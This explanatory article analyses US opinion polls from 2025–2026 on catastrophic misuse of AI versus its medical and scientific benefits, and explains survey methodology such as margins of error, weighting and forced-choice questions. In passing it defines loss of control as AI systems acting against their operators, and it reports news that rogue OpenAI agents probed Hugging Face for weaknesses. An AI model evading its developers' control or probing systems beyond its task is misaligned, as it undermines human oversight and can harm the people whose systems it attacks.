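# How the public weighs catastrophic misuse of AI against its scientific and medical benefits

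## What the surveys ask and how to read them

Most opinion surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) cover everyday matters such as jobs, schools and privacy, but some also cover extreme outcomes. Pollsters seldom ask directly whether people think AI is more likely to help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or to bring breakthroughs in science and medicine. They tend to ask about the danger and the benefit separately, in different words, and sometimes they ask about a similar danger instead. Comparing the answers therefore means checking what respondents were judging and how the pollster recruited them.

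### What counts as catastrophic misuse

Catastrophic misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause mass death or destruction. The standard example is a person or group getting an AI system's help with a weapon of mass destruction, which can be chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, the questionnaire for a survey on AI and other global risks, described the use of such weapons to respondents as "creating international crises and killing large numbers of people".

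Catastrophic misuse differs from ordinary crime in scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, puts both under the heading of malicious use, listing scams and blackmail along with biological and chemical weapons. So someone who tells a pollster that criminals will exploit AI may be thinking of a phone scam that uses a cloned voice. The number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe is a matter of convention. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced AI models, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to a law firm's summary, Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The model only has to "materially contribute" to the deaths, according to a California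 Assembly committee analysis.

The law's "catastrophic risk" is broader than catastrophic misuse because it also includes a model evading its developer's control. This is loss of control, in which AI systems cause harm by acting on their own, against their operators' wishes. In misuse, a person intends the harm. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) poisons a water supply on someone's orders, that is misuse, however little the person did themselves, but if nobody wanted the agent to do it, that is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" only for graver scenarios, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

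Military use by states is also a separate matter. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) defines military AI as systems developed for or deployed by the military, which includes logistics software as well as autonomous weapons. Expecting attacks by foreign governments is also different from expecting attacks by terrorists. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, nearly nine in ten US adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the US within 20 years (Semafor, *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds*, 2025). Such an attack could be a hack of a power company that kills no one, so the figure is a poor estimate of the share who expect an AI-assisted epidemic.

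In biology, the danger and the benefit are unusually closely linked, because much of what scientists must know to stop a pathogen is what makes it harmful. An AI system that can work out why a virology experiment failed is as useful to someone making a biological weapon as to someone developing a vaccine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an early demonstration in which researchers took a tool designed to make molecules less toxic and, with trivial modifications, used it to make them more toxic.

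### Likelihood, worry, hope and preference

Polls about the same danger can measure different things. Perceived likelihood is how probable a respondent thinks an outcome is, expressed in words or as a percentage. Worry is how much the outcome troubles them. Hope is wanting a good outcome, whatever its chances, and preference is what they want companies or governments to do.

Ruth, a hypothetical respondent, is a retired teacher who thinks there is a 3% chance that someone will use AI to start a deadly epidemic in the next ten years. This frightens her more than anything else about AI, because such an epidemic could kill her grandchildren. Her brother has Parkinson's disease and she hopes above all for a cure, though she gives AI only a one in five chance of finding it. She would like the government to slow the AI companies down. These views are consistent, and psychologists have explanations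 for why people can dread events they think are unlikely. But a poll about probability will count Ruth among those who think an attack unlikely, and a poll about fear will count her among the very worried, so a headline based on only one of them would misrepresent her views.

An expected benefit is a good outcome that the respondent thinks AI will bring, so Ruth's cure, which she only hopes for, does not count. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures expected benefits fairly cleanly. In February and March 2026 the centre, part of the University of Pennsylvania, asked US adults what type of impact AI would have on "medical research and discoveries" over the next ten years; 57% expected a positive one and 16% a negative one. Of the 13 areas the centre asked about in two rounds of interviews, this was the only one where more people expected good than harm.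 But the question doesn't measure how large a benefit people expect, so someone who expects slightly faster drug trials gives the same answer as someone who expects the end of cancer.

A pollster can name a benefit of AI and ask how likely it is. In an October 2025 poll described in Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025), 60% of Americans said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would help solve "complex problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change". A drawback of this wording is that it combines two very different problems in one item.

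Some questions can be mistaken for measures of expected benefit. In May 2026, 71% of US adults told CBS News (2026) that AI companies are trying to encourage AI's use to make scientific and medical advancements. A respondent could believe this and still think the attempt will fail.

Preference questions are easy to misread in a similar way. In *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a survey by the US advocacy group Demand Progress, 54% of adults chose more government oversight even if AI progress slows, 23% chose faster progress even with less oversight, and 23% were unsure. Another question in the survey mentions AI "helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon", but only as an example of a harm for which Congress might shield companies from liability. The 20% who favoured the shield gave no opinion on whether AI will help someone do this. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people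 in nine countries about military AI and found that those who perceived more risk from AI were somewhat more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they saw it as a strategic necessity. The researchers had expected the opposite.

Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and noted that researchers often treat perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust as the same thing, though they are different. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) analyzed 189 public opinion studies and found that 88% of the questions concerned what people know or believe about AI, while only 4% concerned emotions.

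### Expecting harm and benefit together

It is tempting to read polls on AI as a contest between optimists and pessimists. But expecting harm and expecting benefit are not opposites, and sometimes the published percentages are enough to prove that many people do both. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of respondents expect AI to help someone commit mass murder and 70% of the same respondents expect it to bring major medical advances. Out of every 100 people, 30 do not expect the advances. Even if all 30 of them are among the 60 who expect the harm, another 30 people are left who expect the harm and the advances. More generally, if *a* per cent expect one thing and *b* per cent expect another, then

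minimum share expecting both = *a* + *b* − 100,

or zero if the sum comes out negative. The maximum is the smaller of the two figures, here 60%. To find where between 30% and 60% the truth lies, one needs a cross-tabulation, which is a table of how the people who gave one answer replied to the other question. Pollsters often leave it out.

The calculation works on real polls. In the Gallup poll on foreign governments, six in ten Americans also believed that AI would improve US scientific research, as Semafor reported. Since nearly nine in ten held the expectation about foreign governments, at least close to half must have expected both. In May 2026, 78% told CBS News that AI companies are trying to give themselves more power, and 71% said the companies are pursuing scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% must believe both.

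In the spring round of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 57% of adults expected AI to do good things for medical research, but only 17% expected its overall impact on the United States to be positive. Subtracting the second figure from the first shows that at least 40% expected a medical benefit without expecting a positive impact overall.

Some pollsters let respondents say directly that good and bad balance out, and many choose that answer. In 2026, 52% of US adults told Gallup (2026) that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, while 39% said more harm and 9% more good. Dreksler and colleagues warn that leaving out the middle answer when reporting results can mislead readers. In a British government survey, 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI and 14% saw more benefits than risks, but quoting only those figures would omit the largest group, the 43% who said the two were equal.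 A forced-choice question, which makes respondents pick one of two or more options, can also hide this group if none of the options fits their view.

### Who answers

Pollsters select a probability sample at random, and every member of the population has a known chance of being chosen. Some dial random telephone numbers, as the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) did in May 2026, with live interviewers calling landlines and mobile phones. Others recruit a standing panel at random and then draw from it for each survey. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026), from a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, reports that about 24.9% of the households NORC selected joined the panel, and 29.7% of the members it invited completed the July survey. The combined response rate was 7.4%, or roughly one in fourteen. Even with random selection, the people who respond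 may differ from those who don't.

An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys. The Harvard-Harris Poll (2025) drew its 2,413 registered voters from several such panels in October 2025. Opt-in samples are quick and cheap, but nobody knows how likely a given citizen was to be included. Most research on AI attitudes does not use probability samples, in which that likelihood is known. In Dreksler and colleagues' database, which runs to 2023 and consists mainly of academic work, 18% of surveys used probability samples. Another 43% recruited people online without any adjustment to make them resemble the population.

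Pollsters usually adjust by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others. If under-30s make up 20% of the population but 10% of the sample, each of them counts double. Pollsters adjust for many traits at once, and the weights can become quite uneven. CBS News adjusted its May sample for gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote, and the weights ran from 0.1 to 5.0, so the most heavily weighted respondent counted fifty times as much as the least.

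Weighting can correct only for traits that the pollster has measured in the sample and knows for the whole population. This is a particular concern for surveys about AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring round, 72% of heavy AI users expected a positive impact on medical research, compared with 31% of people who had not used AI in the past month. If heavy users are more likely to join online panels than others of the same age, sex and education, an opt-in poll will overstate how much benefit the public expects, even after weighting by those three traits.

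### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range around a survey figure that allows for chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample it is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the share giving an answer, written as a fraction, and *n* is the number of respondents. The 1.96 sets the range wide enough to catch the true figure in 95% of samples. With *n* = 2,000 and *p* = 0.5, the fraction under the root is 0.25/2,000 = 0.000125. Its square root is about 0.0112, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0219, or about ±2.2 percentage points. A result of 50% is thus compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 48% to 52%. Pollsters usually quote the margin for 50% because it is the largest; at 10% it would be ±1.3. Halving the margin takes four times as many interviews.

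Weighting increases the margin of error because the result depends more heavily on the people whose answers count most. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and other features of the survey multiply the variance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a design effect of 1.67 for its summer round, so its 1,320 interviews were about as precise as 790 from a simple random sample. Not every pollster includes this effect in its published margin. The table compares the margin from the simple formula with the published margin for the polls above and for one by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

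| Pollster | How it reached people | Interviews | Simple formula | Published margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP-NORC, July 2026 | Random panel | 1,165 | ±2.9 | ±3.7 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, May 2026 | Random telephone numbers | 1,316 | ±2.7 | ±3.4 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Random panel | 1,320 | ±2.7 | ±3.5 |
| CBS News, May 2026 | Online panel | 2,064 | ±2.2 | ±2.7 |
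| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Text message and online panel | 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 |
| Harvard-Harris Poll, October 2025 | Opt-in panels | 2,413 | ±2.0 | ±2.0 |

The last two pollsters also weighted their samples, but their published margins match the simple formula. With weights as uneven as Annenberg's, the Harvard-Harris margin would be about ±2.6. Ranking these polls by their margins would therefore be a mistake, and the opt-in poll with the smallest margin is not the most trustworthy of the six. For an opt-in sample, the formula also holds only if the weighted volunteers behave like a random draw. CBS News says its margin leaves out any bias in who joins the panel or responds to a particular survey. No margin covers errors caused by a badly worded question either.

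Chance matters most for results reported separately for subgroups, such as women or people under 30. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer round included 213 people aged 18 to 29. The simple formula gives a margin of error of ±6.7 points for them, or about ±8.7 if the design effect is the same as for the full sample. The margin on the difference between two groups of that size is around 12 points, so a ten-point difference could easily be due to chance.

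## Two US polls of September 2026 on harm by people, harm by AI and scientific advances

In the second half of September 2026, CBS News and Quinnipiac University each published a national poll of Americans' views on the dangers of AI. Most people in both polls were worried that AI systems might harm or even wipe out humans, but AI acting by itself was not the most common concern in either. CBS also found optimism about science, and Quinnipiac had asked about medicine in March.

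### CBS News in September and May

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, opens with the remark that Americans think AI, like any powerful new technology, "could be used for good or bad". CBS found optimism about scientific advances and concern that AI may take jobs, but more pessimism than optimism overall. Most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about another danger. Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it.

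People who worry about models acting on their own are worried about losing control of them. Like Ruth's dread of an epidemic, this worry doesn't show how probable people think the harm is.

The optimism about science is harder to interpret because the phrase in CBS's summary, "scientific advances in AI", could mean discoveries that scientists make with AI or improvements in AI itself. Someone might be optimistic that chatbots will keep improving but expect no new medicines. CBS's finding that pessimism outweighs optimism also includes views about jobs, so it isn't a direct comparison of hopes for cures with fears of weapons.

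An earlier CBS News poll of 2,064 adults, conducted from 13 to 15 May, asked more specifically whether AI companies and developers were encouraging AI's use for each of four purposes. Seventy-eight percent said they were encouraging its use to give themselves more power, 78% to replace human workers, 71% to advance science and medicine, and 68% to make tasks easier for people.

Chance does not explain the seven-point gap between power and science. Because the same people answered both items, the margin of error on the gap depends on how many of them answered the two differently. At most 51% could have done so (the 22% who said no to power plus the 29% who said no to science), which would make the margin about ±3.8 points.

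CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), the network's article on the May poll, describes power and the replacement of workers as the "top motives" that people see. But respondents did not have to rank the motives. Someone who thinks a company spends nine-tenths of its effort on curing cancer and one-tenth on extending its own influence would answer yes to both items. The 78% and 71% figures therefore mean that slightly more people see some desire for power than see some interest in science. Most people could still think science is the stronger motive.

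The 71% also doesn't measure the share who expect scientific benefits from AI. That share could be higher, because someone who thinks the companies don't care about medicine might still expect university researchers to find cures with the companies' products. And a company that seeks power may want market share or influence over legislators, which is very different from causing mass death. The May results are evidence of how Americans see the companies, but they provide almost no evidence of how Americans weigh catastrophic misuse against medical progress.

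### Quinnipiac's choice between humans and agents

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity.

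For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 March, the Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed a random sample of 1,397 adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March. The margin of error was ±3.3 points, including the design effect. In a poll that precise, a 19-point lead like the one for humans would have a margin of about ±6 points, so the lead is much too large to be the result of sampling error.

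It is a lead in a forced choice, though, and a forced choice of this kind only records which of two concerns is greater. It contains no information about how likely people think either outcome is. Consider three invented respondents:

| Respondent | Chance of mass harm by people using AI | Chance of mass harm by AI acting alone | More concerned about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 0.2% | 0.1% | Humans |
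| Ben | 60% | 50% | Humans |
| Carla | 5% | 20% | Humans |

Someone who thinks both dangers are remote would count towards the 52%, and so would someone who thinks each is about as likely as not. So would someone who thinks AI acting alone is four times as likely to cause mass harm as people misusing it, but who is equally concerned about both because deliberate cruelty is harder to bear, since Quinnipiac asked about concern rather than likelihood. The results would be the same in a country where everyone was calm about both dangers and in one where everyone was close to panic.

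The forced choice also doesn't measure how much more one danger concerns people than the other. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that people turning AI against others worries Americans "much more" than the threat from future AI itself. The figures show only that more Americans put people first than put AI agents first. Suppose ten respondents rated their concern from 0 to 10. Six give humans a 6 and agents a 5, and the other four give humans a 3 and agents a 9. Six of the ten would choose humans as the greater concern, but the average concern would be 4.8 for humans and 6.6 for agents. Nothing suggests that American opinion follows this pattern, but a 52% to 33% split doesn't rule it out.

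There is still a good reason to make people choose between dangers. Respondents who can rate each danger separately often call all of them very concerning, so the pollster learns little about their priorities. The public's order of concern might be useful to a government deciding whether to spend its next dollar on screening orders for synthetic DNA or on testing AI agents for disobedience, though it shouldn't be treated as a forecast.

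It is also unclear what respondents had in mind. "Harm to humanity" sounds grave, but Quinnipiac's wording mentions no weapons or number of deaths, and "humans" includes governments, companies and criminals as well as terrorists. Some people may have thought of a nerve agent and others of mass surveillance or drone warfare. In March, 51% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they opposed the military using AI to select targets, so respondents may well have counted armies among the humans. The two options also overlap, since a respondent who pictures a terrorist giving orders to an autonomous agent could reasonably pick either. The 52% therefore includes people whose main concern is catastrophic misuse and an unknown number who were thinking of something else.

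### Concern about human survival

Quinnipiac also asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In total, 73% were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not at all. This concern extended beyond the 33% who put autonomous agents first, since at least 40% of adults (73 minus 33) were concerned about human survival without naming agents as the greater danger. The share who both chose humans and were concerned about survival must be between 25% and 52%.

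People can worry about both dangers and still rank one first. Some respondents may also have had the same danger in mind in both answers, since a future AI system could threaten human survival because a person had used it to design a pathogen. Quinnipiac's survival question was about what AI systems might do to humanity and did not specify whether a person or the AI itself would be responsible.

The 73% figure measures worry, and the question's wording made it easy to agree. Respondents had to be concerned only that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand may find that concerning enough. Saying so over the telephone also requires no sacrifice. The result therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of Americans expect AI to wipe out humanity.

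In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 34% thought it would do more good than harm, and 13% gave no opinion. Quinnipiac described the result as little changed since March. A question about people's own daily lives is likelier to bring to mind job losses and fake videos than an epidemic or a cure. The question also lacked a middle answer, equal amounts of harm and good. Just over half of Americans chose that answer when Gallup offered it earlier in the year, and some of Quinnipiac's 53% would presumably have chosen it too. The figure is therefore best read as showing which way people lean when they have no middle option.

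### Medicine in the March poll

In March, Quinnipiac had asked the same harm-or-good question about health care. Forty-five per cent thought AI would do more harm than good there, and 43% thought the opposite. The margin of error on that two-point gap is about ±6 points, so it is a tie. Respondents were more negative about the other areas in the same poll. For daily life, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good, and for education the figures were 64% and 27%.

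Quinnipiac's tie between harm and good in health care seems surprisingly negative beside the Annenberg Public Policy Center's result from almost the same weeks, when 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and discoveries and 16% expected a negative one. Both organisations used probability samples, but Quinnipiac interviewed by telephone, gave no time frame and made people choose between harm and good, whereas Annenberg asked about the next ten years. The most likely reason for much of the gap, though, is that the polls asked about different subjects. "Health care" includes insurers that refuse claims, hospitals that replace staff and chatbots that give bad advice (a fifth of Americans told Quinnipiac they had used AI tools for medical advice), while "research and discoveries" makes people think of laboratories. A person can expect AI to find new drugs and also expect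 it to make visits to the doctor worse.

Quinnipiac's earlier figures also suggest that wording affects the answers. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked about "medical advances" in April 2025, and 59% thought AI would do more good than harm, against 24% who thought it would do more harm. When Quinnipiac asked about medicine again less than a year later, in different words, the share expecting more good was 16 points lower. An advance is good almost by definition, so the older wording invited a favourable answer. Some of the fall may still be real, because the share expecting more harm in daily life rose from 44% to 55% over the same period, and Quinnipiac had not changed that question. Only a poll that asks both versions of the medical question at once could show how much of the change came from the new wording.

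The March poll also asked people what they would want if it were proven that an AI tool read medical scans more accurately than a human. Eighty-one per cent wanted to rely on both the AI and a human, 14% on the human alone and 3% on the AI alone. O'Neill saw in this the "lack of trust in AI" that runs through the whole poll. Among 2,500 adults CBS News (2026) interviewed that same month, those who wouldn't want AI handling their finances or driving their taxi were also more likely to say the military shouldn't use it for analysis, so a general unease about AI may lie behind many of these answers.

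Yet someone can trust the AI completely and still choose both. Quinnipiac stipulated that the AI was better than a human, but not that it was better than a human and the AI together, and two readers may catch a tumour that either would miss alone. Adding up the answers, 95% wanted a human involved and 84% wanted the AI involved, so they don't amount to a rejection of AI. Because Quinnipiac told respondents to assume the AI's benefit, their answers show how they would want it used but can't show whether they expect AI to deliver that benefit. Reading scans is also routine care rather than scientific discovery.

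### The other September polls

Politico published a poll two days before CBS did, with a question closer to perceived likelihood. The polling company Public First interviewed 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September. The published margin of error, ±2.2 points, does not account for weighting. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%.

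The answers on Politico's scale are hard to turn into probabilities. "Almost certain" describes how likely something is, but "significant" and "moderate" can also describe how much a risk matters. Many people would call a 5% chance of extinction significant, but not a 5% chance of rain. In the Politico poll, 37% called the risk at least significant. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a lower figure from a poll by the magazine *The Argument*, in which 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The difference in wording may explain the gap. A voter who puts the chance at 10% could truthfully call the risk significant in one poll and extinction unlikely in the other, so the two results are not evidence of a ten-point rise over the summer. The samples also differ,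 because *The Argument* left out adults who are not registered to vote.

In Jain's poll, most voters who thought extinction likely did not consider AI a leading political issue. While 27% of voters thought extinction likely, 25% thought so without naming AI as one of their two most important issues. Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two.

Politico came closer than other pollsters that month to asking people to weigh danger against benefit. In its poll, 48% said AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. About a fifth chose neither. Each answer combined a policy with a reason for it, so someone who wanted a pause to protect jobs, but thought today's AI was nowhere near good enough, could choose the pause only by accepting reasoning they disagreed with.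 The question also described the risks and benefits of the two courses of action only vaguely. A respondent with a sick child might have answered differently if it had mentioned cures for rare diseases, and another might have done so if it had mentioned a man-made plague.

Other questions about speed gave results that look different. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 people from its random panel between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of ±2.9 points. Quinnipiac offered four options for what US companies should do, and 30% of respondents said companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% said they should slow down. The combined 77% is far more than the 48% who chose Politico's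 pause, but most of the 77% chose a slowdown rather than a stop. This fits CBS's finding that Americans want to slow AI but not to stop it. Support for independent safety standards reached 86%, even if the standards slowed development.

None of these questions about pace asked people to give up anything as concrete as a cure, so they don't show how many people would accept slower medical progress for a smaller chance of catastrophe. In the AP-NORC poll, people rated several aims for government policy separately. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting technological innovation, so at least roughly three in ten rated both aims highly. Those people apparently see no need to choose between the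 two aims, though the poll didn't ask them to.

### The news in September 2026

Respondents to these polls had probably heard a good deal about AI going wrong. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, and Elon Musk had called for slower development of advanced AI, according to The Express Tribune. On 16 September, the day Politico released its results, The Express Tribune reported that rogue OpenAI agents had probed Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, for weaknesses two months before a major hack. Quinnipiac's release begins with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". President Trump resisted a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage, and data centres had become an issue in major races ahead of the midterm elections, as Ortutay and Sanders describe.

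The September polls do not show whether the news caused the high levels of concern, because each gives only one reading, taken after the warnings had begun. Quinnipiac found that 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents than about humans, but that share could have risen or fallen since July. If 20% would have said so in July, the stories about rogue agents may have frightened a lot of people. If 45% would have said so, concern about agents lost ground to concern about humans despite those stories.

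The earlier polls that exist give little support to the idea of a sudden change in September. On daily life, Quinnipiac's 53% in September was slightly below its 55% in March, and the big rise had come before March. For two polls of the March sample's size, the margin of error on the change is about ±4.7 points, so the share may have risen a little, fallen a little or stayed the same. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good grew from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and Gallup had these results by the summer. In August, a survey in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found half of Americans worried about AI and 30% angry about it, up from 19% angry in late 2024.

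The news could have affected opinion even if the overall trend was flat. Rutgers found that overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest held steady at about 46% between late 2024 and August 2026, but only because a fall among Democrats from 56% to 44% offset a rise among Republicans from 45% to 56%. Opposing changes could also have offset each other in Quinnipiac's figure on daily life between March and September, with the warnings alarming some people while others grew used to AI. Or opinion could have jumped in August and settled again before Quinnipiac began interviewing.

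About half of respondents to the Politico poll thought AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity really believe it, while 26% thought they say it to make their products seem more powerful or important. If these warnings changed opinion, they may have made people who thought the leaders sincere more afraid of AI, and some of those who doubted them more cynical about the companies.

News also affects which questions pollsters ask. Editors commission questions about human survival when the subject is in the headlines, so several alarming results can appear within two weeks even if nobody has changed their mind.

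To measure the effect of the news, a pollster would have to put the same question to comparable people before and after it. Interviewing the same people both times is better still, because differences between samples then can't explain a change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) uses this design, with 1,241 people answering in both February–March and June–July 2026. Another round in the autumn would show how their views changed over a period that included the September warnings, but it would not separate the effect of the warnings from that of the election campaign, the fights over data centres or anything else that happened in between. To do that, researchers would need an experiment in which a randomly chosen half of the respondents read a news report about rogue agents before answering. Even this would measure the effect of one article on one day rather than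 of weeks of coverage.

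## The Anthropic survey of 52,000 Americans on hopes for cures and fears of terrorism

The September polls produced little evidence specifically about terrorism or cures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had asked Americans about both roughly ten months earlier in a much larger survey, the Anthropic Public Record. The polling company YouGov interviewed 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its opt-in online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025, and Anthropic (2026) published the first results on 12 June 2026.

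YouGov drew 52 separate samples, one for each state, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. The target was about 1,000 interviews in most of them and about 500 in Puerto Rico and five thinly populated states. The samples ranged from 232 interviews in Alaska to 1,902 in New York. The whole sample was then weighted by state, age, gender, education and race or ethnicity to match the US population aged 16 and over.

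### Hopes

Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's came first at 48%. Helping people with disabilities followed at 36%, then making technological progress and making life easier in general, each at 23%. Providing therapy and relieving loneliness ranked near the bottom.

If everyone had picked three of the 17 hopes at random, each hope would have drawn about 18% of people. Curing disease drew about 2.7 times that share, helping people with disabilities about twice that share, and the two hopes at 23% only slightly more. The comparison is useful because each person had at most three picks, so choosing one hope left fewer picks for the others. All 17 percentages could add up to at most 300%. The top four added up to 130%, which left at most 170% for the other 13, an average of about 13% each.

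The result also depends on how Anthropic divided up the list. If it had listed cancer and Alzheimer's separately, some people would have used two picks on cures and others would have chosen between them, and neither disease might have reached 48%. Helping people with disabilities, which was listed separately, is also partly a medical hope. Between 48% and 84% of people chose at least one of the top two hopes, depending on how many picked both. The 52% who left out curing disease named three other hopes, which doesn't mean they are indifferent to cancer.

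Americans' expectations about AI in medicine are more divided than their hopes. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. Respondents were split on whether AI would improve or worsen outcomes for patients, and 60% were uncomfortable with its use for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. Like Quinnipiac's question about health care, Pew's questions cover more than research, so the results don't contradict the Annenberg Public Policy Center's more favourable result on medical discoveries. Anthropic asked about expected discoveries only in a later survey of its staff and the public, described in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026).

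### Fears

Anthropic used a different kind of question for fears. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, flagged each one they felt "personally concerned by" and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted ratings of 2 ("somewhat worried") or higher as worried. By this measure, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about cognitive dependency (people losing the ability to think for themselves) and 52% about misinformation. Criminal use and surveillance were also among the most common fears.

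Anthropic's text doesn't give the percentage of respondents who worried about terrorism, but it must lie between 27% and 50%. For every harm except job loss, dependency and misinformation, most respondents said they were not worried, so fewer than half worried about terrorism. More people worried about terrorism than about AI "going rogue", which came last at 27% according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Anthropic's text mentions no separate item on biological, chemical or other weapons.

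Terrorism is the closest of the named harms to catastrophic misuse, but the two only partly overlap. A respondent who worries about terrorists using AI to make recruitment videos or plan a shooting may never have thought about engineered pathogens. Another may fear an epidemic started by a hostile government or a scientist with a grudge, but not consider that terrorism. The share who worry about catastrophic misuse could therefore be lower or higher than the share who worry about terrorism.

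Anthropic concluded that Americans tend to be more concerned about misuse than about misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. A forced-choice question from Quinnipiac produced the same order in September 2026, and the two formats differ so much that neither is likely to explain it. The Decoder goes further and reports that Americans worry "far more" about misuse, but terrorism's lead over rogue AI could be anything from about one point to more than 20. The harms also differ in size, since The Decoder describes the rogue AI item as AI destroying civilisation, while a terrorist attack might kill five people. Someone who worries about AI agents cutting off a city's electricity, but not about the end of civilisation, could therefore count as unworried about rogue AI.

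The 27% is much lower than the 73% who told Quinnipiac in September that they were concerned about future AI systems threatening human survival. Both pollsters included people who were only somewhat worried, so a stricter cut-off doesn't explain the gap. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing concern in the same month, so part of the gap may be a real increase in alarm. But a telephone interviewer who asks about a single danger makes the respondent think about it, while people given a list of 20 can select only the few that strike them most.

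The word "personally" may have lowered the figures for terrorism and rogue AI too. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, collected data on 16 concerns about AI in October 2025, just before Anthropic's survey. It found that people were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives. Few Americans expect to be caught in a terrorist attack, but most people with a job can imagine losing it.

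People may think of terrorism even less often when they aren't shown a list of fears. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected fears and hopes from 330 US participants and grouped them into themes, each with contributions from at least ten people. Much as in Anthropic's survey, job loss was the most common fear, with 144 mentions, and advances in medicine and other social services were the most common hope, with 74. Irresponsible use of AI, for example by countries or businesses, had 66 mentions, and AI becoming uncontrollable had 49. Terrorism and weapons did not form themes of their own, though participants might still have said they were worried about both if asked.

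### Why the two results can't be compared

Anthropic warns that the numbers for hopes and fears aren't comparable, and the table shows why. If the figure for terrorism were 40%, for example, comparing it with the 48% for curing disease wouldn't establish that slightly more Americans are hopeful than afraid.

| | Hopes | Fears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items on the list | 17 | 20 |
| Items a person could choose | 3 | Up to 20 |
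| What counts | A place in the top three | A worry rating of 2 or more out of 5 |
| Highest possible total for the list | 300% | 2,000% |
| Average per item | At most 18% | Between 32% and 50% |

The published results imply that the average respondent worried about at least six of the 20 listed harms, but fewer than ten. The top three fears add up to 172%, and each of the other 17 was at least 27%, so the total is at least 631%, or 6.31 harms per respondent. The total must also be less than 1,000%, because one of the 17 was at 27% and the other 16 were all below 50%. Only curing disease exceeded 40% on the list of hopes, whereas a score of 40% would be quite ordinary on the list of fears.

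The difference in question format alone can produce almost any gap between the percentages for hopes and fears. If everyone in a country rated their worry about terrorism at 3 out of 5 and their worry about job loss, dependency and misinformation at 4, Anthropic's method would find that 100% of the population worried about terrorism. Asking for their top three fears, as Anthropic did for hopes, would give 0%. Similarly, if Anthropic had asked people to rate each hope, nearly everyone might have said they hoped at least somewhat for a cure for cancer.

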